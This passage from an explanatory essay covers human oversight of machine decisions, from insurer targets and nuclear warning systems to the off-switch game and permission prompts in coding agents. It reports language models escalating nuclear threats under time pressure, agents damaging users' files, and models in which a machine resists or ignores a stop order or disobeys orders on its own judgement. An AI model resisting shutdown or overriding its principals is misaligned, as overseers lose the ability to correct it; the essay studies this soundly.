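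Athey and colleagues argue that giving an employee the final say can be worthwhile because it motivates effort, even when the machine's choices suit the organisation better. In the earlier example from their model, the machine's success rate was 80%, and the employee's was 60% with the final say and 20% without it. Suppose the organisation's best option is worth 100 to it and the employee's favourite is worth 90.

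- If the employee has the final say, they choose their favourite whenever they know what it is, and otherwise follow the machine if it has an answer. The organisation can expect 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 100 = 86.
- If the machine has the final say, the employee's knowledge matters only when the machine has no answer. The organisation can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 90 = 83.6.

The advantage of 2.4 comes entirely from the extra effort. If the employee had the final say but still found out only 20% of the time, the organisation could expect just 82. If the employee's favourite is worth less than about 86, the extra effort no longer makes up for the worse choices, and the machine should have the final say.

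Like the less reliable machine mentioned earlier, another odd design identified by Athey and colleagues can make sense when a good machine would make employees much less careful. If employees have the final say, the organisation might use an "antagonistic" machine, which sometimes recommends options they dislike, so that they work harder to avoid relying on it. These results assume that employees make an effort only to get the options they prefer. Pay, blame or pride in the job could also change how much effort they make.

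### Loss of skill

People who rely on a machine may also become worse at the task it helps with. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported on clinics in Poland that had introduced a program to highlight possible growths. According to *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, doctors working without the program found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced and about 22% afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so changes in the patients or in working conditions might explain part of the fall.

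*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with a similar program, and recorded how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 mm across.

| | Before | With the program | Afterwards, without it |
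|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The program helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group had clearly gained or lost skill. The less experienced doctors' later figure was higher than their first, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors.

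The trial was large enough for its results to make a fall as big as the Polish one unlikely. However, it used a different measure, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage. The evidence that experienced people lose skill is therefore mixed. The Norwegian doctors had all done at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand, so the trial didn't test what happens to people who learn the job with the machine from the start.

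### What the organisation rewards

A person may notice that a machine is wrong and still have good reason not to override it. EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with a machine designed to reduce bias and others with a machine that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

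A dispute over nursing-home care in the United States shows how an employer can penalize staff for overriding a program's recommendations. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, sells Medicare Advantage plans, a privately run form of the public health insurance for older and disabled people. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing them with 6 million other patients in a database.

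Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents that set targets for naviHealth's case managers. In 2022, case managers had to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the program's estimate. In 2023, the target was less than 1%. The 2023 target applied to the combined stays of each case manager's patients. One case manager had 27 patients, including a man in his 80s to whom the program gave 17 days. If the program had given all 27 patients 17 days, they would have had fewer than five extra days to share among them.

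Three former case managers told Ross and Herman that the company had let staff deviate less and less from the estimates. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for late paperwork and for missing its performance goals, including this target.

UnitedHealth told STAT that naviHealth did not use the program to deny care, or encourage employees to use it that way. NaviHealth said that the target was one of several performance measures, and that it did not apply the target to individual patients. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) adds that only doctors can deny coverage, and that they do so using Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict. Case managers, whom the company calls care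 coordinators, can approve care but not deny it. The program helps them decide when to review whether a patient still needs to stay.

The two accounts do not entirely conflict. A doctor may decide every denial, but a coordinator first decides whether to approve more days or send the case to the doctor, and a 1% target discourages approval. The company employs about 1,500 coordinators for continuing stays and about 122 of these doctors. The doctors have the formal authority, but the coordinators and whoever sets their targets could hold much of the real authority.

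Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that their remaining claims depend on whether the company broke a promise in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and doctors, and documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions. It did not require the program's source code.

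The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the company introduced both together, the finding doesn't show how much of the increase came from nH Predict. UnitedHealth Group still denies the allegations in its September *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), and notes that the court has not certified the case as a class action. The patients had until 14 October to disclose their expert witnesses under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), so the main question was still open that autumn.

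Insurers have a reason to watch for unnecessarily long stays, since nursing homes have long profited from them. But a target for keeping stays close to the program's estimate rewards staff for following the estimate whether or not it suits the patient. A target based on how many patients returned to hospital, or how many denials were overturned on appeal, would give staff a reason to override the estimate when it was wrong.

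### Making people think before they see the advice

Many systems show the machine's assessment first and ask the person to confirm or change it, so the person may never form their own view. In the experiments in *The impact of AI errors*, which imitated RisCanvi, people judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Wrong support made their judgements less accurate, especially if they saw it before judging for themselves.

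Judging first means the person has to work through every case, which uses up much of the time the machine could have saved. It may also weaken the influence of good advice. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who gave their own diagnosis first scored slightly lower than those who saw the model's first, though the difference could be due to chance.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this approach and two others: a pause before the advice appeared, and advice that appeared only on request. Participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal with a healthier one. All three approaches made them less likely to accept wrong advice than when they saw the advice and an explanation immediately, although they still accepted some of it. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong advice. People who enjoy demanding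 mental work benefited more than others.

When time is short, people can spend more of it on the cases where the machine's confidence is lowest. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found in *Deciding Fast and Slow* that giving people more time on these cases, together with an explanation, improved decisions when the machine had low confidence and was wrong. But this approach leaves less time for high-confidence cases, so it does nothing to catch the errors among them.

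### Planting errors

Another remedy is to plant errors for people to find. Airport X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into some scans of real bags, then tell screeners whether they spotted the weapons. This is done because people often miss things they rarely see. When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, the participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

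If a machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, adding 40 cases with planted errors would raise the share of cases with errors from 1% to nearly 5%, for 4% more work. Someone would also have to keep the planted errors from reaching real patients or applicants. The machine would seem to make errors almost five times as often as it does, which might cause the distrust that Dietvorst and colleagues found. The evidence from picture searches doesn't show that planted errors help people spot a wrong diagnosis or risk score.

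### Giving advice only where it helps

A machine can also withhold its advice in some cases, or design its advice around what the person already knows. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested both approaches with 1,083 people in an online hiring game. Each participant decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. The participant knew which role an applicant wanted, while the machine knew only the applicant's personality type. All the engineers were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone who made the best use of either fact alone would be right 76% of the time.

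| Advice from the machine | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Its best guess for every applicant | 76.2% |
| Its best guess, withheld for two of the five personality types | 78.8% |
| Advice designed for sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% |
| Advice designed for those applicants, and withheld for the same two types | 80.1% |

Withholding some of the machine's best guesses raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. People already knew they should hire engineers, so another method ignored engineers when designing the advice, which raised accuracy by 5.4 points. Combining the two methods was no better. In theory, a perfectly rational person would have made only one mistake in 25 with the combined method, but it may have been too complicated for real participants. Of the 961 people who received advice, 376 failed at least one question about how their machine worked.

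To use this method, an organisation must know what its staff know and when they will ignore the machine. The best design also relied on people to overrule bad advice about engineers, so it would work poorly in a workplace with strong automation bias. The participants' task was unusually easy because the game told them that every engineer was good, so they knew exactly which cases were exceptions, like the professor's broken leg in Meehl's example.

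### Limiting the number of overrides

If people override too often, an organisation could ration their overrides. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out in *Budgeting Discretion* how someone should use a limited number. Suppose a caseworker has one override left and two cases to go. In half of all cases an override achieves nothing, and in the other half it improves the outcome by 10 on average. Keeping the override for the last case is worth 5 on average, so the caseworker should use it on the first case only if it would improve that outcome by more than 5. It makes sense to save overrides when a few cases would benefit enormously, and to use them early when the gains are all similar.

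Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where staff sometimes depart from the usual rule for assigning housing. Departures were most common on Mondays and early in the financial year, and shifted towards whichever type of housing had recently gained free places. This fits with staff rationing their overrides, but staffing and intake schedules could also explain the timing. The comparison doesn't test whether a limit leads to better decisions.

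A limit on overrides would prevent good ones as well as bad ones. The bail judges who did better than the machine overrode it about as often as the others, so a limit would have constrained both groups about equally. NaviHealth's 1% target worked much like such a limit, except that only longer stays counted toward it.

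## What should happen when there is no time to check a warning?

Most remedies for careless approval take time, such as asking people to judge a case before they see the machine's answer, but some decisions leave very little. The extreme case is a computer warning that nuclear missiles are on their way. The US president would have a few minutes to decide whether to fire missiles in return, and nobody can call back a missile once it is launched.

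### From detection to the president

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and one fired from a submarine could arrive sooner. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, say the launch sequence for a US response takes at least five minutes, which leaves at most 25 for everything else.

*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, describes what has to happen in that time. Satellites or radars pick up a launch. Analysts interpret the data and consider whether an attack makes sense given the current international situation. Two sensors that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a ground radar, must both report the attack. Officials then hold a conference to compare the evidence, and if they judge the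 threat serious, they bring in the president, who alone can order a nuclear strike. By then, the president might have two or three minutes left to decide, according to *When it comes to nukes and AI*.

The deadline comes from launch under attack, the option of firing land-based missiles before incoming ones destroy them. The United States adopted it in 1979, when officials feared that a surprise Soviet attack could wipe out its Minuteman missiles and command posts. Missiles in silos can't move, whereas submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can take off and later turn back. Chambers and colleagues say that successive administrations have made it policy not to rely on launch under attack, but the president can still choose it.

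### The alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false and told his superiors so. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar showed no missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches.

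Keating (2026) suggests in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people have Petrov in mind when they call for a "human in the loop". Petrov's knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably start was private information, like the professor's broken leg. But we can't infer much from one success about what other officers would have done with the same screen and the same few minutes.

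The United States has had similar alarms. In 1979, someone loaded a test scenario of a Soviet attack into the warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another false warning. Chambers and colleagues point out that people identified every past false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision. This is reassuring, but there have been few serious alarms. Even if people had caught 20 out of 20, the record would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%.

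### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if the event it looks for hardly ever happens. Bayes' rule shows why:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm).

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an attack happens on one day in 100,000. A sensor detects 99.9% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000. In 10 million days there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect nearly all of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

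| Evidence | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| An alarm from one sensor | 1% |
| The same alarm in a crisis that makes an attack 100 times as likely | 50% |
| Alarms from two sensors with unrelated errors | 91% |
| Alarms from two sensors, if 1% of the first one's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the second | 48% |

Requiring two different sensors to agree is therefore very valuable, but it loses much of its benefit if a small share of errors come from a cause that affects both, such as a hacker feeding them false data.

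Nobody knows what probabilities to use, because no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack and engineers can't check whether a warning system's estimates are calibrated. Falcone and colleagues note that developers would have to train a machine-learning system largely on simulations, which depend on intelligence about other countries' missiles. A system trained on Russian and Chinese missiles might misread a new North Korean one. They also expect automation bias, because operators would see the system correctly report "no attack" day after day. That record wouldn't show whether the system could detect a real attack.

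Before launching, the president should be at least as sure that the attack is real as the action threshold, C / (C + H), where C is the loss from launching on a false alarm and H is the extra loss from holding back when the attack is real. Retaliation can't stop missiles already in the air, so by waiting the president mainly loses the use of the silo missiles. If C is 9 times H, the threshold is 90%, which the two unrelated sensors in the table just pass. If C is 99 times H, the threshold is 99%, and none of the evidence in the table is enough.

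H seems relatively small. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds of silo missiles survive a first strike, and the submarines would still be at sea. Waiting also has a high option value, because explosions, or their absence, would show within half an hour whether the warning was true.

### Decide under attack

Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, proposes a way to wait without giving up the power to respond. A retired admiral, he once commanded NORAD, the joint US and Canadian organisation that watches for missile attacks. His "decide under attack" option would work as follows:

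1. A warning arrives, and the president is unsure whether it is real.
2. The president orders a response that will begin in a few hours. It would use submarine missiles, bombers that take off immediately, and any silo missiles that survive.
3. If the warning is false, the command system is still intact, and the president cancels the order before the response begins.
4. If the attack is real, the response goes ahead, even if the president is dead and the command system is in ruins. A president who survives, and can still reach the forces, can change the response in light of new information.

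Winnefeld sees four possible outcomes without this option, shown in the first two rows of the table below. He considers two of them preventable disasters: a launch on a false warning and a failure to respond to a real attack. The third row shows what the delayed order would do.

| The president's choice | If the attack is real | If the warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | The United States retaliates | The United States starts a nuclear war by mistake |
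| Do not launch | The United States may be unable to respond | A close call |
| Order a delayed response | The United States retaliates some hours later | The president cancels the order |

Once the president has given the delayed order, retaliation happens unless someone stops it, so an attacker gains nothing by killing the president. Winnefeld stresses that adversaries must know about the option for it to deter them.

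Winnefeld concedes that one risk remains. If a false warning led to an order, and then the whole command system failed or the president became incapacitated with no successor at hand, nobody could cancel the response. He considers this combination extremely unlikely, but based on the many exercises he has observed, he thinks it highly likely that a president would be uncertain in those few minutes.

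The safety of a delayed order also depends on how readily presidents would give it. They would find it easier to give than an immediate order because they could cancel it. Suppose presidents would launch immediately on 1 in 100 false warnings but order a delayed response to 50 in 100. The delayed order would still be safer, as long as cancellation failed less than once in 50 attempts.

Falcone and colleagues go further than Winnefeld, who would let a president launch at once if certain of an attack. They want to replace launch under attack altogether, because they think that even having the option creates pressure to use it. Under their proposal, the president could also choose which forces to prepare, for example keeping bombers on the ground to make escalation after a false alarm less likely. They argue that the delay would help against hackers who tried either to paralyse the president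 with doubt during a real attack or to provoke a launch with a fake one.

Falcone and colleagues admit a possible weakness. An enemy might fool several systems with a fake attack and then cut communications. A single attacker would then have caused both the false warning and the failure to cancel, so the two would be less of a coincidence than Winnefeld assumes. They reply that if no missiles had landed, other means of communication would still work, and there would be hours to use them.

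### The case for keeping prompt launch

Chambers and colleagues published their study three months before Winnefeld's article, so they do not discuss his proposal, but they oppose giving up the ability to launch quickly. They argue that Russia might become more optimistic about a first strike if it were confident of destroying the silo missiles on the ground. A president who could fire hundreds of missiles within minutes makes such a strike much riskier.

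They also reject "de-alerting", which means physically changing missiles so that launching them takes hours or days. In a crisis, both sides would race to make their missiles ready again, and the side that was ahead would have a reason to strike first. Crews might also lose their skills if they no longer had to be ready every day.

They think a massive launch when there is no threat at all is extremely unlikely. They worry more about a misjudgement during a war, when leaders might have too little time to work out what an enemy hoped to achieve with a limited nuclear strike. They recommend training the president's advisers, making forces and communications harder to destroy, and looking for earlier signs of an attack.

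These arguments count more against Falcone and colleagues' plan than against Winnefeld's, which keeps the missiles ready and preserves the option to launch immediately. But under Winnefeld's plan a president would still face some time pressure, because they would have to decide within minutes whether the evidence was good enough to use that option.

### What governments have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted versions of this commitment later that year. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

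Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he wouldn't call the 2024 statement an agreement, because it was one sentence that appeared in both governments' accounts of a meeting. The statement is also narrower than the US promise, which covers the information that reaches the president. A machine that mistook clouds for missiles could mislead a leader without violating the 2024 statement. Neither text bans AI from warning systems. Chris McGuire, another former official, argues in the same discussion that AI will greatly improve them.

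Governments have added little since. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, which limited US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports that they also agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reports that they set no timetable. Neither account mentions a new promise about AI.

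At a conference in December, the 75 parties to the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

It is unclear how the United States puts its promise into practice. A senior official told Politico that the administration supports human control, but Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists could find no standing Pentagon guidance on AI in nuclear command, as Futurism reports. In an interview with War on the Rocks (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that the Pentagon gives nuclear uses of AI less attention than planning and intelligence analysis.

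### Why a state might automate a threat

A government might want to give up control to make its threats more believable. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains that a nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. If a machine will carry out the threat automatically, the other side can no longer count on a leader having second thoughts.

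A survey experiment tested whether automating a nuclear threat makes it more credible. British members of parliament and members of the British public considered a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on countries that come to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible if Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down. Answers to an imaginary scenario may not predict what a government would do, but they show why a state might want to automate its threats. The problem for that state is that a machine nobody can stop would also act on a false alarm.

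In the nearest historical example, the Soviet system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, a person still decided whether to launch. If the system detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a more junior officer. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine make that decision, and that arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines are more serious dangers.

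An AI in charge might also respond badly to deadlines. Dnevnik.hr's *Britanska studija pokazuje da umjetna inteligencija bira nuklearnu eskalaciju* describes a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London in which language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. ChatGPT mostly avoided nuclear escalation in open-ended games but consistently increased its threats under a time limit.

### More information and less time

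Machines can also put pressure on people who keep the final say. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI can deliver warnings, images and interpretations faster than leaders can absorb them. Even accurate information can mislead. If an AI correctly reports that mobile missile launchers are moving, a worried official might read too much into it.

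Their other concern is "psychic numbing", the tendency for people's feelings not to keep pace with the number of victims. In an experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans, 31.6% supported a nuclear strike that would end a war with Iran by killing 100,000 civilians. In another group, 27.6% supported a strike that would kill 2 million. When participants then saw both options side by side, support for the larger strike fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%. Participants had exact casualty figures, so better predictions would not have helped. They had difficulty weighing the outcomes, and a few minutes leaves little time to do that.

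People sometimes hurry when they don't have to. In spring 2026, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report wrongly stated that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report's author had used AI. According to Keating, military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. Ships are slow, so there was probably time to check the report first.

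Target selection raises the same problem on a larger scale. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, suggested about 1,000 targets that day. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. An optional intelligence check might have caught the error, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out.

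*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites military sources who blamed outdated data and the people who reviewed it, and who said an AI might have noticed the school. They may well be right, but the number of targets still affects how carefully people can review each one. Reviewing 1,000 targets at half an hour each takes 500 hours, or 21 people working for 24 hours without a break. A surprise attack gains something from hitting many targets at once, but this building could not move and the United States chose when to attack, so the military largely set the deadline for this target itself.

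### When the pilot should obey the machine

In some aviation emergencies, the machine's instruction should take priority over a person's. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide over Überlingen in Germany. Each had a collision-avoidance system, which coordinates with the other plane's system to direct one crew to climb and the other to descend. The system directed the Russian crew to climb, but an air traffic controller, who didn't know this, told them to descend. They followed the controller, while the cargo crew followed their system and also descended. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board.

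International rules now explicitly require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This is justified because the system's instructions take into account what the other plane's crew has been told to do, and because less than a minute remains when it issues them. Unnecessary maneuvers also do little harm. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary climb, pilots should obey any alarm that has more than about a 0.01% chance of being real. They should therefore obey even if, as with the single missile sensor, only 1% of alarms are real.

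Automatic ground-collision avoidance goes beyond warning the pilot and takes control of the plane. The US Air Force began using it on F-16 fighters in 2014. The system compares the plane's predicted path with a map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It acts only when the pilot has almost no time left to react, so it rarely interferes with deliberate low flying, and the pilot can override it. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness during a hard turn and so could not decide to pull up.

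### Machine authority, safe inaction or more time

When there is no time to check a warning, an organisation can give the machine authority, make it safe to do nothing, or redesign the system so that people have more time. Machine authority suits collision avoidance because unnecessary manoeuvres do little harm, engineers can measure the error rate over many flights, and the pilot seldom has important information in the last seconds that isn't in the machine's data. A missile warning differs in each of these respects, so greater speed or accuracy would not be a good enough reason to let a machine launch missiles in response.

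For nuclear weapons, making inaction safe is the more promising approach. Submarines that can survive an attack and communications that still work after one reduce what a president loses by waiting, which raises the action threshold even if nobody knows how accurate the sensors are. The drawback is the expense. Chambers and colleagues say that putting land-based missiles on mobile launchers would be the most direct way to make US forces more survivable, but would be costly and politically unpopular.

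Winnefeld's delayed order creates time after a warning, and other measures could create it beforehand. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that China, Russia and the United States agree to notify one another before missile launches, so that fewer tests look like attacks. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes AI software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks, and suggests that AI could also detect faulty sensors.

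A military can use the time a machine saves to check its targets or to do more in the same time, as with the 1,000 targets in Iran. To keep some of that time for checking, it could require a new look at recent images before any strike on a building, unless the target poses an immediate threat.

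## Should an AI agent wait for human permission before it acts?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to write text and to take actions, such as running code, deleting files, sending messages or spending money. Most of what people ask an agent to do could wait a few minutes for a check, whereas missile warnings leave almost no time for one. Waiting for permission is a good rule if the person giving it can tell good actions from bad ones. In practice people approve nearly every request, so an agent should mainly ask about the actions that could do the most harm, especially those nobody can undo.

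### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a machine that is supposed to serve a person but is unsure how much the person would value a particular action. Let U be that value, which is positive if the action would help and negative if it would do harm. The machine has three options:

- It can act without asking, which yields U.
- It can stop, which yields 0.
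- It can propose the action and wait. The person then allows it, which yields U, or forbids it, which yields 0.

A person who judges correctly allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. That amount is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average can't be lower than the average of either:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the machine's best choice without the person. Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and stopping is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person forbids the action whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the gain from waiting, here 6 − 2 = 4, is again the value of information, since the person's answer reveals whether U is positive.

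The game addresses the worry that an advanced AI certain of its goal may have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, because they are probably preventing a mistake when they do.

### When the person makes mistakes

If the person gives the wrong answer at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

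0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

At an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 5. At 40% it is worth 2, the same as acting without asking, and above 40% the machine should act without waiting.

The limit is 40% because that is how often the machine would be wrong if it acted alone. If it were 95% sure that the action was good, acting would be worth 9 and waiting 9.5 − 10e, so waiting would be better only if the person were wrong less than 5% of the time. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the machine should wait only if the person is more likely to be right than it is, which is also the rule in learning to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor.

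Errors do less damage if people make them mainly when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a formula for human error that has this property. With one setting, a person is wrong 45% of the time about a choice worth 1 but only 12% about a choice worth 10. Waiting would then be worth 4.8 in the example.

### Objections to the result

The original game assumes no penalty for getting the person's answer. If there is one, waiting is worthwhile only when the penalty is smaller than the gain from waiting. In the example, that gain is 4 if the person is always right, 3 if the person is wrong 10% of the time, and 1 if the person is wrong 30% of the time. *The Oversight Game* (2025) includes such a penalty in its model, in which a machine chooses whether to act or ask and a person chooses whether to trust it or step in.

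Asking too often can also make the person's answers worse. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the machine and the person each know something the other doesn't. If the machine asks only about doubtful actions, the person can treat a request as a warning. If it asks about everything, the person can't tell which actions are doubtful, and may forbid good ones or stop correcting bad ones.

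Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that always waiting can be a mistake even if the person reasons perfectly and answers at no cost. A person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer has an old or a new operating system, and only the machine knows which of the two its deletion code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

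| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the machine always asks but doesn't say which system the code is for. A person with the old system refuses, because the average value is −1, and a person with the new system agrees, because the average is +2. This policy averages 1 over both systems. If the machine runs code for the old system without asking, and asks only about code for the new one, the average rises to 1.75. If it always asks and says which system the code is for, the person can approve the code only when it matches their system, and the average is 2. A request for permission therefore needs to include the facts the person lacks.

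Another objection is that a machine has a reason to wait only while it is uncertain. A machine that is sure its action is good can only lose by asking someone who might wrongly forbid it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person sometimes errs, a machine in its model will leave the decision to the person only if it is uncertain whether its action is good. Developers could make a machine less certain than the evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful. The machine was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so the remedy is good calibration.

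The most serious problem is that the machine may misjudge what people want. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a robot that receives a series of orders, uses them to estimate what the person values, and disobeys if it calculates that another action would be better. If the person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with an accurate model of the person's values does better than one that always obeys. But a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about disobeys too often, and can do worse than one that always obeys. Adding irrelevant factors to the model makes the robot more obedient.

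Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot follows every order and checks whether its model, given only that order, would have selected the same action. If the two often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

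Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows why such a check may not be enough. In one example, there is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the machine's goal, so that it counts a loss of 50 as a gain of 54. An order to stop doesn't change its calculation, because it would expect to gain by continuing, regardless of what the person wants. The loss occurs in half of the cases with this error, or 5% overall, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Since the person can never gain more than 2, they can expect to lose on average by using the machine.

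If the machine instead has to obey a stop order whatever it calculates, the person can get 1 when the machine works properly and 0 when it doesn't, an average of 0.9. Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the program is wrong. The machine must also have no incentive to interfere with the module, but he leaves open how to ensure this.

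### How often people say yes

The permission systems in today's agents resemble Carey's module more than the off-switch game. The software around the language model blocks certain actions until someone approves them, however confident the model is. This guarantees that the agent waits, but the person may still make a bad decision.

Most of the published figures come from coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. Most requests are for harmless commands, so, as with the prison staff in Catalonia, human review should be judged by whether people say no when they should.

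Anthropic ran that test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. But that doesn't explain why the refusal rate was lower later in the session. The drop suggests that approval had become a habit.

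If the person in the off-switch example approved every good action and, like the testers, 86% of the bad ones, waiting would be worth about 2.5 points. That is only half a point better than acting without asking, so even a small loss from interrupting the person would cancel the benefit.

The same users are more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents before starting work. Users know better than the machine what they want from a plan, but they often can't see the technical effects of a command they are asked to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these 105 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files.

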